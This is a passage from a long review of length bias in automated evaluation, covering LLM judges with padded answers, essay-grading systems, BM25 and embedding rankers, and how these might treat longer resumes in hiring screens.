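Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, so newer judges cannot explain why they found so much less length preference than Soumik did. Of those five, Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest preference for expanded answers, yet its correlation on MT-Bench was 0.0011. Claude Sonnet 4, the only one with a noticeable preference for shorter answers, had a correlation of 0.0035.

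The two studies used different texts. Soumik's longer answers were mostly padded versions of the shorter ones, so a preference between them is fairly direct evidence about length. In MT-Bench, two models wrote each pair independently, so the answers can also differ in accuracy, relevance and style. These differences can hide an effect of length or be mistaken for one.

The gap between 0.25 for summaries and less than 0.011 for chat answers is harder to explain. Both figures are correlations between length differences and verdicts, and both studies used texts that models wrote without a strict length limit. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, were also used in both. The difference in task is one plausible reason, because a longer summary usually covers more of the article, whereas a longer chat answer may contain useful explanation, repetition or an additional mistake. This would fit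 Hu and colleagues' finding that length affects verdicts through the information a response carries. It would not explain why the MT-Bench correlations are so close together, so there may still be a problem in the calculation.

How much the answers differ in quality also matters. Ye, Wang and colleagues (*Justice or Prejudice?*, 2025) tested padding on pairs in which one answer was already better. Their framework, CALM, makes one change to a comparison and checks whether the verdict changes. For each of 500 questions in mathematics and science, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer and then lengthened the worse one.

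The six judges gave the same verdict before and after padding in 88% to 98% of pairs. A judge's verdict may change even when the answers don't, so Ye and colleagues also repeated the original comparison, and the verdicts matched in 97% to 99.9% of pairs. Verdicts therefore changed about 2 to 11 percentage points more often after padding than after repetition.

This looks much weaker than the +0.40 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in Soumik's test, but the same bias could produce both results. Suppose a judge chooses the longer answer with probability

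sigmoid(q + b)

where q is the longer answer's lead in quality and b is a bonus for length. If the answers are equally good and b is 0.85, the judge chooses the longer one 70% of the time, for a score of +0.40. If the longer answer is worse by three points, the same bonus raises its chance of winning only from 5% to 10%. A test with a wide quality gap can thus make a substantial bias look small.

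Ye and colleagues found that other biases disturbed the judges more on conversational answers than on factual ones, and they offer a similar explanation, that the conversational answers differed less in quality. Zarei and colleagues' results also fit the idea that an irrelevant feature can decide between two texts when little separates them. Once the word budget had made their summaries similar in length, reversing the order of the summaries switched the winner in 24% to 53% of forced choices, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

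Judges have probably improved since 2023 in some respects. A current model seems very unlikely to choose a duplicated list in 21 cases out of 23. Norman and colleagues go further and contrast their correlations with the larger effects in studies from that year, but those studies used different measures. Measuring how much the bias has fallen would require giving old and new judges the same test. The direction of the bias also varies between judges. Ye and colleagues found that as answers grew longer without getting better, some judges favoured them more and others favoured them less.

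### Whether explicit reasoning helps

A judge that reasons before its verdict might detect that a long answer contains nothing new. The evidence for this differs between tests where one answer is better and tests where neither is.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen 3 models with "thinking" mode on and off. The prompt was the same in both modes, but with thinking on, the model wrote out its reasoning before judging. For the length test, the researchers took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench and had another model lengthen the rejected answer with relevant but redundant sentences.

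The four-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict after the change to the answers 73.9% of the time with thinking off and 83.5% with it on. The gain in consistency was larger on difficult chat requests (from 59.5% to 71.9%) than on reasoning problems (from 88.3% to 95.1%).

Another test by Jayarao and colleagues suggests that most of this gain has little to do with length. They added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, claiming that one of the assistants volunteered at an animal shelter. On the same two categories of request, average consistency rose from 84.3% with thinking off to 92.8% with it on, so thinking seems to make the judge more consistent in general. Padding still changed more verdicts than the irrelevant sentence did, by about ten percentage points with thinking off and about nine with it on. The comparison is rough, because the padding test used only requests with verifiable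 answers.

On Soumik's expansion pairs, the step-by-step prompt left Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for longer answers unchanged and strengthened or created one in the other four judges. But the prompt improved Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially attractive one.

These results are compatible if reasoning mainly helps a judge find differences in quality. When the padded answer contains a mistake, a judge that works through it may spot the mistake and choose the shorter answer. When both answers state the same facts, there is no mistake to find, and the judge may base its choice on the extra detail instead.

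Fewer ties could partly explain the increased preference for longer answers. On MT-Bench, the step-by-step prompt cut Claude's ties from 24% of verdicts to 4%, leaving more close comparisons in which length could affect the verdict. But GPT-4o called more ties with this prompt, and its preference for longer answers rose the most.

CALM also tests how reasoning affects judges' general accuracy. Asking the six judges to solve the problem themselves before comparing the answers raised their accuracy by about 1% to 7% in relative terms. Ye and colleagues did not report whether the judges also became less sensitive to padding.

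The expansion pairs are the closer comparison for resumes. Padding a resume does not usually introduce errors that careful reading would expose, so a judge's ability to find mistakes offers little protection against it.

### Instructions and bias detectors

The simplest correction is to tell the judge to ignore length. Jayarao and colleagues did this in some of their rubrics, where they also told the judge to penalise padding. In one rubric, for pairs meant to expose length bias, they told it not to use length as a tie-breaker. With the rubrics, the largest judge's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 68.9% on difficult chat requests but fell from 95.1% to 93.2% on ordinary ones, which include the length-bias pairs.

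These figures are weak evidence of the instruction's effect, because the rubrics also covered accuracy, clarity and compliance with the request, and any of those criteria could have caused the changes. To isolate the effect, a tester would have to run the same prompt with and without the instruction, on texts that differ only in length. Without that comparison, the tester cannot know whether a judge that ignores length would have ignored it anyway, or whether one that still favours long text would have favoured it more if not instructed.

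Models can often recognise padding when asked to look for bias. In a test by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo correctly identified length bias in 90% of cases and Claude 3.5 in all of them. A separate check before or after the verdict therefore looks promising, but the percentages don't measure false alarms, so a check that flagged every long answer would also catch all the padded ones.

Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025), trained a separate model to check a judge's verdicts for bias. This model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, then writes an analysis and labels the verdict as biased or not. If the label is "biased", the judge gets the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the loop reaches a set limit.

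To train the detector, the researchers had a larger reasoning model explain whether each verdict was biased. They kept an explanation only if its conclusion matched the known answer, which left about 1,670 examples covering four kinds of bias. For length bias, the known answers came from grade-school math problems. Each original pair contained a correct worked solution, averaging 103 tokens, and an incorrect one, averaging 139. The researchers then replaced the correct solution with its final answer alone, about two tokens long. If a judge chose correctly in the original pair but wrongly in the new one, they counted its verdict as biased.

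All the judges they tested did worse when the correct answer lost its working, some of them drastically. With the eight-billion-parameter version of the detector, they did much better on the same pairs:

| Judge | Accuracy without detector | Accuracy with detector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.6% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.8% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.6% | 87.0% |
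| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.2% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 94.0% |

These pairs test more than a preference for length. Removing the working makes the correct answer shorter, but it also removes the evidence that the answer is right. A judge that cannot solve the problem has to choose between a bare number and a wrong solution that looks reasonable. If it chooses the wrong solution, that reflects a mathematical mistake, and perhaps a preference for explained answers, as much as a length bias.

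The results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the detector supplied some of the missing mathematics. Yang and colleagues report that, with the detector, this judge was right on 92% of the shortened pairs, but right on both the original pair and the shortened one only 44% of the time. It was therefore right on at most 52% of the original pairs, where both answers showed their working. Removing a length bias alone should not take a judge from near guessing to 92%. The detector is a reasoning model, so it may have worked out which answer was correct and passed that on in its analysis. Alternatively, it may have steered the judge towards short answers, which would also raise accuracy because the short answer was always correct in the shortened pairs.

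Yang and colleagues checked for that shortcut with a second set of mathematics pairs in which the longer answer was always correct. A version of the detector trained only on the labels "biased" and "not biased" got every pair wrong, apparently because it had learned that the shorter answer is the right one. The version trained on explanations still performed well, so it had learned more than a rule about length.

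That makes the detector useful where an answer is right or wrong and a second model can check it. Two versions of a resume that state the same facts contain no comparable problem to solve, so the detector would have to recognise the padding as padding.

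## Essay length and automated grading

Length has counted towards the grade since the first automated essay graders. Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade (PEG) at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. No program could follow an argument then, so he had the computer measure features that tend to accompany good writing. Page explained the method in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, using two terms he coined. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice, and a "prox" is something a computer can count to approximate it, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

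### How length entered the grade

For the first trial, at least four teachers judged each of 272 high-school essays. A program then measured 30 proxes, including commas, spelling errors and the number of words. Multiple regression found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' judgments:

predicted grade = w₁ × prox₁ + w₂ × prox₂ + … + w₃₀ × prox₃₀

Length had the largest weight, 0.32, just ahead of variation in word length at 0.30. The weights are standardized, so if two essays matched on the other 29 proxes and one was a standard deviation longer, the longer one's predicted grade would be 0.32 standard deviations higher. Padding could also raise the grade indirectly, because commas and prepositions had positive weights and longer essays usually have more of both.

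The predicted grades correlated with the teachers' judgments at 0.71. In a further test on 138 new essays, the correlations among four human judges and the program ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and Page considered the five indistinguishable in practice. He aimed to imitate human grades, so he weighted features by how well they predicted teachers' judgments, whether or not they made an essay better. PEG still worked this way in the 1990s, when Education Week (1995) explained proxes using the example of length, since raters tend to give longer essays higher scores.

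The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL test of English, began using an automated grader, e-rater, in 1999. According to Burstein and Chodorow's *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, ETS had removed direct measures of length from e-rater, even though length correlates with human scores. But length could still affect scores through other features. In version 2.0, the organization feature counted elements such as main points, supporting ideas and a conclusion, and the development feature was the average number of words in each element. Multiplying the two gives a word count, so an essay with eight elements of 40 words has 320 words. Padding each element to 80 words doubles the development value even if it adds no ideas.

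Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, examined how much e-rater improved on length alone in predicting human scores for TOEFL essays. The 1999 version explained little of the variation in scores beyond what length explained. The 2001 version did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary. The 1999 version's high agreement with human readers was therefore weak evidence that it measured anything except length.

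E-rater's scores correlate with essay length partly because of how it weights its features. When Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, gave the features equal weights, the scores were just as reliable but correlated significantly less with length. When human grades rise with length, weights fitted to those grades tend to favour features that also rise with length. Reward models can learn to favour length from preference data in much the same way.

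### The dispute over timed essays

Length predicts human grades well when students write under a time limit. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw of the College Board analysed 2,820 essays from the SAT, the American college admissions test, which then gave students 25 minutes to write. Word count explained 39% of the variance in scores, a correlation of about 0.62.

Les Perelman, a writing specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that the relationship between essay length and score is mostly a product of the time limit. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, he compared data from several tests, including his own at MIT. Length explained 40–60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. It explained 1.7% in a set of untimed psychology essays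 with a 1,250-word limit. The comparison is loose, because the students and tasks differed too. Word limits also make essays more similar in length, which weakens any correlation with length even if graders' habits stay the same.

Test makers reply that length predicts human grades because fluent writers produce more in a fixed time. Page's data give this some support. When the same students wrote two essays about a month apart, the lengths correlated at 0.55, so length partly reflects something stable about the writer. Perelman's figures also fit this explanation, since fluency should affect length less when everyone has time to finish. The remaining dispute is whether a measure of writing ability should include writing quickly on an unfamiliar topic. Perelman thinks it shouldn't, because hardly anyone has to do that outside tests.

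Even if length is a fair sign of fluency, a grader that relies on proxies can be manipulated. Perelman demonstrated this with the BABEL generator, which produces grammatical but meaningless essays that automated graders scored highly. He returned to the subject in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020). The high scores show that a grader can reward an essay without understanding it, but they don't show how much of the reward comes from length, because the essays also contain rare words and conventional paragraphs. Isolating the effect of length would require grading short and long versions of the same meaningless essay.

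### Language models and people on the same essays

A language model can respond to an essay's content without anyone fitting its weights to human grades. On the best-known set of essays, its scores follow length much less closely than human graders' scores do. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) calculated the correlation between word count and score on three essay collections, for both human graders and Llama 3.1 70B. ASAP 2.0 contains essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall grade. DREsS and ELLIPSE contain essays by people learning English, with separate grades for several traits. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0. They correlated ranks instead of raw values, so their figures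 are only roughly comparable with those of Kucia et al.

| Essays | Grader | Human scores and length | Model scores and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| ASAP 2.0, 1,000 essays | Median of 18 models | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| DREsS | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On ASAP 2.0, none of the 18 models' scores correlated with essay length nearly as strongly as human scores did; the highest correlation was 0.51. But the comparison depends on the essays and on what the graders were asked to assess. One Llama model's scores tracked length less closely than human scores did on ASAP 2.0, about as closely on DREsS, and more closely on ELLIPSE. Five of the six ELLIPSE traits concern language, such as grammar and vocabulary, and human scores for them had little to do with length.

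Random error could account for part of the gap on ASAP 2.0, because if a model judged quality less consistently than people do, its scores would correlate less with anything related to quality, including length. Random error could not account for the ELLIPSE result, because it does not usually raise a correlation. ELLIPSE is therefore better evidence of a real difference between model and human graders, although the model might have been responding to better content in the longer essays rather than to their length.

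Rangel and Davalos also compared model scores directly with human grades. In the shortest fifth of essays (up to 234 words), the median model graded 0.52 points above the human grade on a six-point scale. In the longest fifth (478 words or more), it graded 0.78 points below. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found a similar pattern in GPT and Llama models, which tended to overrate short, underdeveloped essays and underrate longer ones with minor errors.

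Models' tendency to avoid extreme grades could explain these differences without any penalty for length. In Rangel and Davalos's sample, 97% of model scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human scores. People mostly give short essays low grades and long ones high grades, so a model that pulls every grade towards the middle will overrate short essays and underrate long ones even if it ignores length. Mathew and colleagues suggest another reason. Every essay with the top human grade contained at least one error that a grammar checker could detect. The models often marked these essays down for errors that people had overlooked, and a long essay has more room for such errors.

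### Comparing essays with the same human grade

A fairer comparison holds the human grade fixed and asks whether a model still gives longer essays higher scores. Rangel and Davalos's median correlations allow a rough calculation (a later section covers regression, which does this more fully). The typical model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.53, and human scores correlated with length at 0.73. If model scores were related to length only through the human grade, their correlation with length would be about 0.53 × 0.73 = 0.39. The actual figure was 0.42. The partial correlation, which removes the part that the human grade accounts for, is

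(0.42 − 0.53 × 0.73) ÷ √((1 − 0.53²) × (1 − 0.73²)) ≈ 0.06

So among essays that people gave the same grade, the typical model scored longer ones only very slightly higher. This is approximate because the medians may come from different models.

The results show that these models have almost no length bias only if the human grades have none. Suppose people gave a 4 to both a 300-word essay and a 500-word essay. If they graded correctly, a model that also scores the two equally is unbiased. If they gave the longer essay extra credit for its length, it must be weaker in other respects, and an unbiased model should score it lower. A model that scored the two equally would then share the human bias. Kucia and colleagues write that, on ASAP 2.0, Llama avoided the human tendency to confuse length with quality. Llama's scores were less correlated with length than the human grades were, but this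 does not show that people confused length with quality. Longer essays may have contained better arguments that Llama's scores did not reflect.

The choice matters because schools often judge a grader by its agreement with people. Rangel and Davalos measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most. It is 1 for identical grades and about 0 for chance agreement. The best open-weight model reached 0.604, while a formula that used only essay length, with grade boundaries fitted to 100 human-graded essays, reached 0.688. Fitting boundaries to the average score of the three best models gave 0.621. Combining that average with length raised agreement to 0.758, slightly above the 0.745 reported between two human graders.

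This improvement comes at a price. In one of the fitted formulas, the combined score was

−6.91 + 0.57 × (average model score) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

Doubling an essay's length adds 1.39 × ln 2, or 0.96 points. In that formula, the boundaries for grades 2 to 5 were at most 0.95 points apart. A student with any of those grades could therefore gain at least one grade by copying out the essay a second time, unless the models gave the longer version lower scores. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length as a feature in consequential decisions because it partly reflects the habits of human raters.

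Stronger models may not need fitting to agree with people. On 50 of the essays, Claude Fable 5.1's agreement with people was 0.748 without any fitting, though the small sample gave a wide 95% confidence interval (0.588 to 0.853). The length correlations cover only the open-weight models, so it is unclear whether Claude's scores, which agreed more closely with people's, also correlated more strongly with length.

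### A grader tested with padding

Adding text to an existing answer avoids the question of whether human grades are right. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, did this with a grader built by their employer, Acuity Insights. Students read about a difficult situation, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and write a short answer about how to handle it. Models from the GPT-5 family assess features of the answer, and a regression turns these into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers took 545 answers and added four kinds of text to each:

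| Text added | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| A copy of the whole answer | 107.4 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the situation | 95.7 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful | 66.0 | 3.28 |

Restating the situation made answers 77% longer but left the average score almost unchanged. The confidence interval rules out an average effect much larger than a tenth of a point in either direction. The stock sentence added only 12 words but raised scores by 0.17 points, so the content of the added text mattered more than its length. Even if the student memorised it, that sentence is not strictly padding, because it describes how the student would behave.

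Duplicating the answer lowered the average score by 0.29 points. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier study by Ravindran and Choi, in which duplication raised an older neural grader's scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The newer grader is less vulnerable to duplication, but duplication is easy to spot, like the repeated lists that GPT-4 usually rejected in 2023, so the restatement is a better test of ordinary padding. The newer grader's results come from one company's test of its own system, which looks for specific behaviours, on answers of about 54 words. A general-purpose judge giving an overall impression of a two-page document could respond differently.

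### Why a long resume is different evidence

The test makers' defence of length depends on conditions that a resume does not meet. In a timed essay, everyone answers the same question in the same number of minutes, so a longer essay can be evidence of fluency. Applicants write resumes without a time limit, often with help, and an employer cannot tell whether a second page took a week or a chatbot wrote it in seconds. If a resume is long because the applicant has had a long career, the evidence of ability is the career, which a screener can assess directly. An essay test is also meant to measure writing, which is not the main skill that employers want to measure for most jobs.

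## How length affects keyword and embedding rankers

Automated essay graders mostly learned their dependence on length from human marks. Designers of keyword rankers write length into the scoring formula. Embedding rankers have no explicit rule about length, but a longer document can still score higher or lower than a short one with the same relevant content.

### The length discount in BM25

The standard keyword formula is BM25, which grew out of work by Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others and first ran in a search system at City University, London. For each keyword in the query, a document earns

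rarity × f × (k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L ÷ A))

and its score is the sum over all the keywords. Here f is the number of times the keyword occurs in the document, L is the document's length in words, and A is the average length of the documents in the collection. The rarity weight is the same for long and short documents, so the examples below leave it out.

The parameter k₁ controls how quickly repetition loses its value. With k₁ at 1.2, a common setting, the first mention of a keyword in a document of average length adds 1 point, the second adds 0.38 and the third 0.20. The keyword can never add more than 2.2 points in total, however often it occurs.

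The parameter b, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the length discount through the expression 1 − b + b × L ÷ A, where L is the document's length and A is the average length. At b = 0, the expression equals 1 for every document, so length has no effect. At the usual setting of 0.75, it equals 1 for a document of average length and 1.75 for one twice as long. A larger value increases the formula's denominator, so each mention adds less to the score.

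Suppose the average resume has 400 words and the only keyword is "payroll":

| Resume | b = 0 | b = 0.75 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mentions in 400 words | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 3 mentions in 800 words | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.22 |
| 6 mentions in 800 words | 1.83 | 1.63 | 1.57 |

At the usual setting, 400 words of padding without the keyword lower the score from 1.57 to 1.29. If the padding contains the keyword three times, the score rises to 1.63. Five mentions in 800 words would score 1.55, just below the original. An applicant who pasted in the whole resume twice would therefore gain a little, unless b were 1.

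Adding a new keyword raises the score more than repeating one. If the 800-word version kept its three mentions of "payroll" and added one mention of another, equally rare keyword from the job description, its score would rise by 0.71 points to 2.00. The score is the same whether the applicant has the skill or has only copied the term.

Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, justify a partial discount by giving two reasons a document may be long. Some authors use more words to say the same thing, so their extra mentions of a keyword mean little, and a full discount would be right. Others cover more material, and a discount would penalise them for the added content. These two cases correspond to the padding and the added content in the two payroll resumes. BM25 cannot distinguish between them, so b is a compromise.

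The discount also depends on the length of the other documents. If every applicant doubled their resume without adding keywords, the average would rise to 800 words and all the scores would stay the same. An applicant who stayed at 400 words while the others doubled would score 1.76 instead of 1.57.

### From text to a single vector

An embedding ranker splits a text into tokens, and a neural network gives each token a vector that depends on the words around it. The model then combines these into one vector for the whole text. Some models do this by averaging them, while others use the vector of a start marker or the last token, which contains information from the rest of the text. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) describes a typical current system, in which BGE-M3 reads up to 8,192 tokens, produces a vector of 1,024 numbers and scores documents by cosine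 similarity. Wilson and Caliskan also used cosine similarity in their resume study, which the next section covers.

Cosine similarity can favour short documents even though it ignores the magnitude of vectors. In *BEIR*, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) trained two small models that differed only in whether they compared vectors by cosine or by dot product, which also depends on their magnitude. The dot-product model retrieved longer documents because long texts tended to get larger vectors. The cosine model favoured short documents, such as the roughly 42,000 entries with a title but no abstract in a collection of 171,000 papers about COVID-19.

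The preference for short documents was weaker in larger models. In *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers*, Ni, Qu and colleagues (2021) trained models of several sizes with cosine similarity. On a collection of arguments, the largest model retrieved documents about twice as long as the smallest model did. This was probably an improvement, because most of the relevant documents in that collection were long.

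Length can affect the cosine because added text changes a vector's direction. In a simplified example, each sentence about payroll has the vector (1, 0), each unrelated sentence has (0, 1), and the job description has (1, 0). A resume with four payroll sentences and two unrelated ones has an average vector of (0.67, 0.33), and its cosine with the job description is 0.89. Adding four more unrelated sentences would lower the cosine to 0.55. Adding four sentences that restate the payroll experience would instead raise it to 0.97, so padding lowers the cosine in this model only if it is unrelated to the job.

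Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a general version of this for a text whose vector is the average of its sentences' vectors. If the text has k sentences and the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between two of them is D, the average distance from the whole text to one of its sentences is

1 − √(1 − ((k − 1) ÷ k) × D)

Variety affects this distance much more than the number of sentences does. With D at 0.4, going from 10 sentences to 20 raises the distance only from 0.20 to 0.21. With 20 sentences, raising D from 0.1 to 0.4 increases it from 0.05 to 0.21. Real models do not simply average sentences, but when Gao and colleagues tested one on groups of ten sentences from scientific papers, the two distances had a rank correlation of 0.88. A resume that moves from payroll to education to hobbies is fairly varied, so its vector may represent each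 part poorly.

Text beyond a model's input limit has no effect on the score. Many older models accept only 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words, so they would process only the first half of an 800-word resume. Padding at the start of such a resume can push real experience past the limit, while padding at the end has no effect. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) describes a common alternative, which is to split a long document into passages and use the best passage's score. This tends to favour long documents, because extra passages can't lower the score and each one is another chance to match.

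### Short documents and early text

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of length in embedding rankers. Dense retrievers are embedding rankers used for search. Fayyaz and colleagues took Wikipedia articles with labelled facts and wrote 250 questions, each with its answer in a single sentence. For each question, they compared a short document containing only that sentence with a long one that added other sentences from the article that did not mention the question's subject. The retrievers consistently scored the short document higher, which Fayyaz and colleagues attribute to the added text diluting the answer.

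Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, repeated the test on 200 pairs with six of the same retrievers. The t-statistic, which is the average difference in score divided by its standard error, averaged 15.57 across retrievers for short over long documents and 5.28 for early over late evidence. With 200 pairs, a t of 15.57 means that the average difference was 1.1 times the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences followed a bell curve, the short document would score higher in about 86% of pairs.

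The researchers then tried to weaken the preference for short documents by changing the query. When a language model rewrote the question, t fell to 6.62, but mainly because the scores became more variable. When a language model replaced the question with an invented passage that might answer it, t fell only to 11.10. The preference remained statistically strong in both cases.

Fayyaz and colleagues also found that scores rose with how often a document mentioned the question's subject and fell with the document's length, much as in BM25. They then tested several biases together by pairing a short document that mentioned the subject repeatedly but lacked the answer with one that had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Each of the eight retrievers tested chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time, including ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model than most of the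 others.

According to *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023), repeating one of two texts several times can also make an embedding model rate the pair as more similar, although the repetition adds no meaning.

The tests of newer embedding models are less direct. Edy, Conti and Macé (2026), in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, pooled 56,718 passages and measured how much adding passages of different lengths harmed search results. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which makes one vector per passage, showed no significant length bias. Jina-embeddings-v4 favoured long passages when it kept a separate vector for every token. In that mode, the score counts only each query token's best match in the passage. The model also processes text from left to right, so adding text at the end leaves the earlier vectors unchanged and can never lower the score.

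The Qwen result is encouraging, but the passages averaged only 199 tokens and differed in content as well as length. Edy and colleagues call for a controlled test.

Newer embedding models have trouble finding longer documents. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on questions that each had one correct document. A model scored 100 for ranking that document first and 0 for leaving it out of the top ten. The average score was 69 when the correct document had up to 512 tokens and 41 when it had more than 1,536. Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 73 to 54, and NV-Embed-v2 from 70 to 16. The questions differed between the length groups, so harder questions may explain some of the drop. Zeng and colleagues link the steepest falls to training on short texts.

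The position of the answer mattered more in longer documents. Moving the answer from the best position to the worst lowered the average model's score by 18% in the shortest group and 41% in the longest. Most models did best when the answer came early, though NV-Embed-v2 favoured late text. The preference seems to come largely from training data. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models on documents with the evidence at the start, in the middle or at the end. The resulting rankers favoured whichever position the evidence had occupied in their training data.

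For an applicant, where padding goes may matter as much as its length. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) reports that inserting irrelevant text at the start of a document changed its vector more than inserting it at the end, with a drop in similarity up to 12.3% larger. A vague opening summary could therefore do more harm than a vague closing paragraph.

### Why resumes may behave differently

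Longer texts also tend to get vectors that lie close together. In Zhou and colleagues' *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024), the accuracy of the embedding model BGE fell from 75.6% to 59.0% as texts got longer. They argue that the attention mechanism, which mixes information between tokens, smooths away more of the differences between texts as the input grows. Long documents with similar vectors get similar scores for any given query, so short documents end up at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 would see many short resumes, even if short resumes scored no higher on average.

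Gao and colleagues argue that the underlying cause is changes of topic within a text, not length. They also point out that crowding embeddings together does not always harm search. The average distance between sentence embeddings was about 0.2 in one popular model and 0.8 in another, yet the two models performed about equally well.

In a November 2026 test, researchers cut 20,000 online comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, which kept the topic and author of each text fixed (*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*). With the embedding model BGE, the similarity among the comments rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. Jina AI, a developer of embedding models, warns in *On the Size Bias of Text Embeddings and Its Impact in Search* that longer texts generally get higher similarity scores whatever they contain. A fixed cut-off, such as rejecting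 every resume below 0.75, could therefore favour long resumes.

Different kinds of query may explain why this seems to contradict the preference for short documents. Fayyaz and colleagues asked one-line questions about a single fact, which one sentence can answer completely. A job description may run to several hundred words and list ten requirements, which no single sentence can match. Because it is long, its vector may also lie in the crowded region where the vectors of other long texts are. An embedding ranker could therefore prefer short documents for short questions and long resumes for long job descriptions. The test with invented passages shows that a longer query does not always remove the preference for short documents, but those passages still concerned one fact. There is little evidence from hiring, although the encoder in one academic CV sorter lost accuracy once researchers controlled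 for length.

### Cross-encoders

A cross-encoder reads the query and the document together and outputs a relevance score. An embedding ranker compresses a resume into a vector without using the job description, whereas a cross-encoder can give weight to the experience the job requires, such as payroll work, and little to everything else. This should make it less prone to dilution. It is also slower because it must process every resume again for each new vacancy, so search systems usually apply it only to documents that a faster ranker has already selected.

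How cross-encoders respond to length is less clear. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that cross-encoders are less sensitive than embedding models to where the relevant text appears, but leave a large-scale test to future work. A model that is robust to position can still give padded text a lower or higher score. Cross-encoders also have input limits, and the job description counts toward them.

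### When a ranker chooses what a judge reads

In a two-stage screener, the ranker determines which resumes reach the judge. *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best* (Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested a system in which an embedding model selected the resumes closest to a job posting and a language model then summarised them. When the researchers changed an applicant's name to suggest a different gender or race, on average 45.75% of the top five resumes dropped out of the top five. Trivial edits, such as adding ten typos or removing line breaks, sometimes had effects of similar size. The study did not vary length, but padding changes far more of the text than a new name does, so it could plausibly change which resumes are shortlisted too.

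The ranker and the judge may have opposite length biases. Suppose the short payroll resume has a 60% chance of making the shortlist and the padded one 40%, because the ranker gives relevant details less weight in long texts. The judge then recommends 30% of shortlisted short resumes for interview and 40% of shortlisted padded ones. The short version's overall chance is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, and the padded version's is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. A test of the judge alone would find a clear bias towards length, although the system as a whole slightly favours brevity. A keyword ranker could create the reverse conflict if repeated keywords got a resume shortlisted and the judge then marked it down for repetition.

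If the judge compares several resumes in one prompt, the order in which the ranker passes them on can also influence the judge. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) finds that when language models reorder a list of search results, the original order affects how well they do.

Shortlisting also distorts the correlation between length and score among the resumes that remain. If the ranker penalises length, a long resume needs better qualifications than a short one to get through. The long resumes on the shortlist will then tend to be stronger, and a judge that ignored length would still give them higher scores. An employer who looked only at those scores could conclude that the system favours long resumes, even though the ranker had already rejected many long ones.

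## Tests of resume length in automated hiring

Five studies from 2024 to 2026 varied or measured the length of job applications, but none reports whether a longer resume beats a shorter one that states the same facts. In two of them, researchers shortened resumes by removing facts. In the other three, they added a section on languages and hobbies, padded the resumes of both candidates in each comparison, or counted the words in cover letters. All five studies were designed to answer other questions, and their results are not evidence that long resumes win or lose.

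### Resumes with content removed

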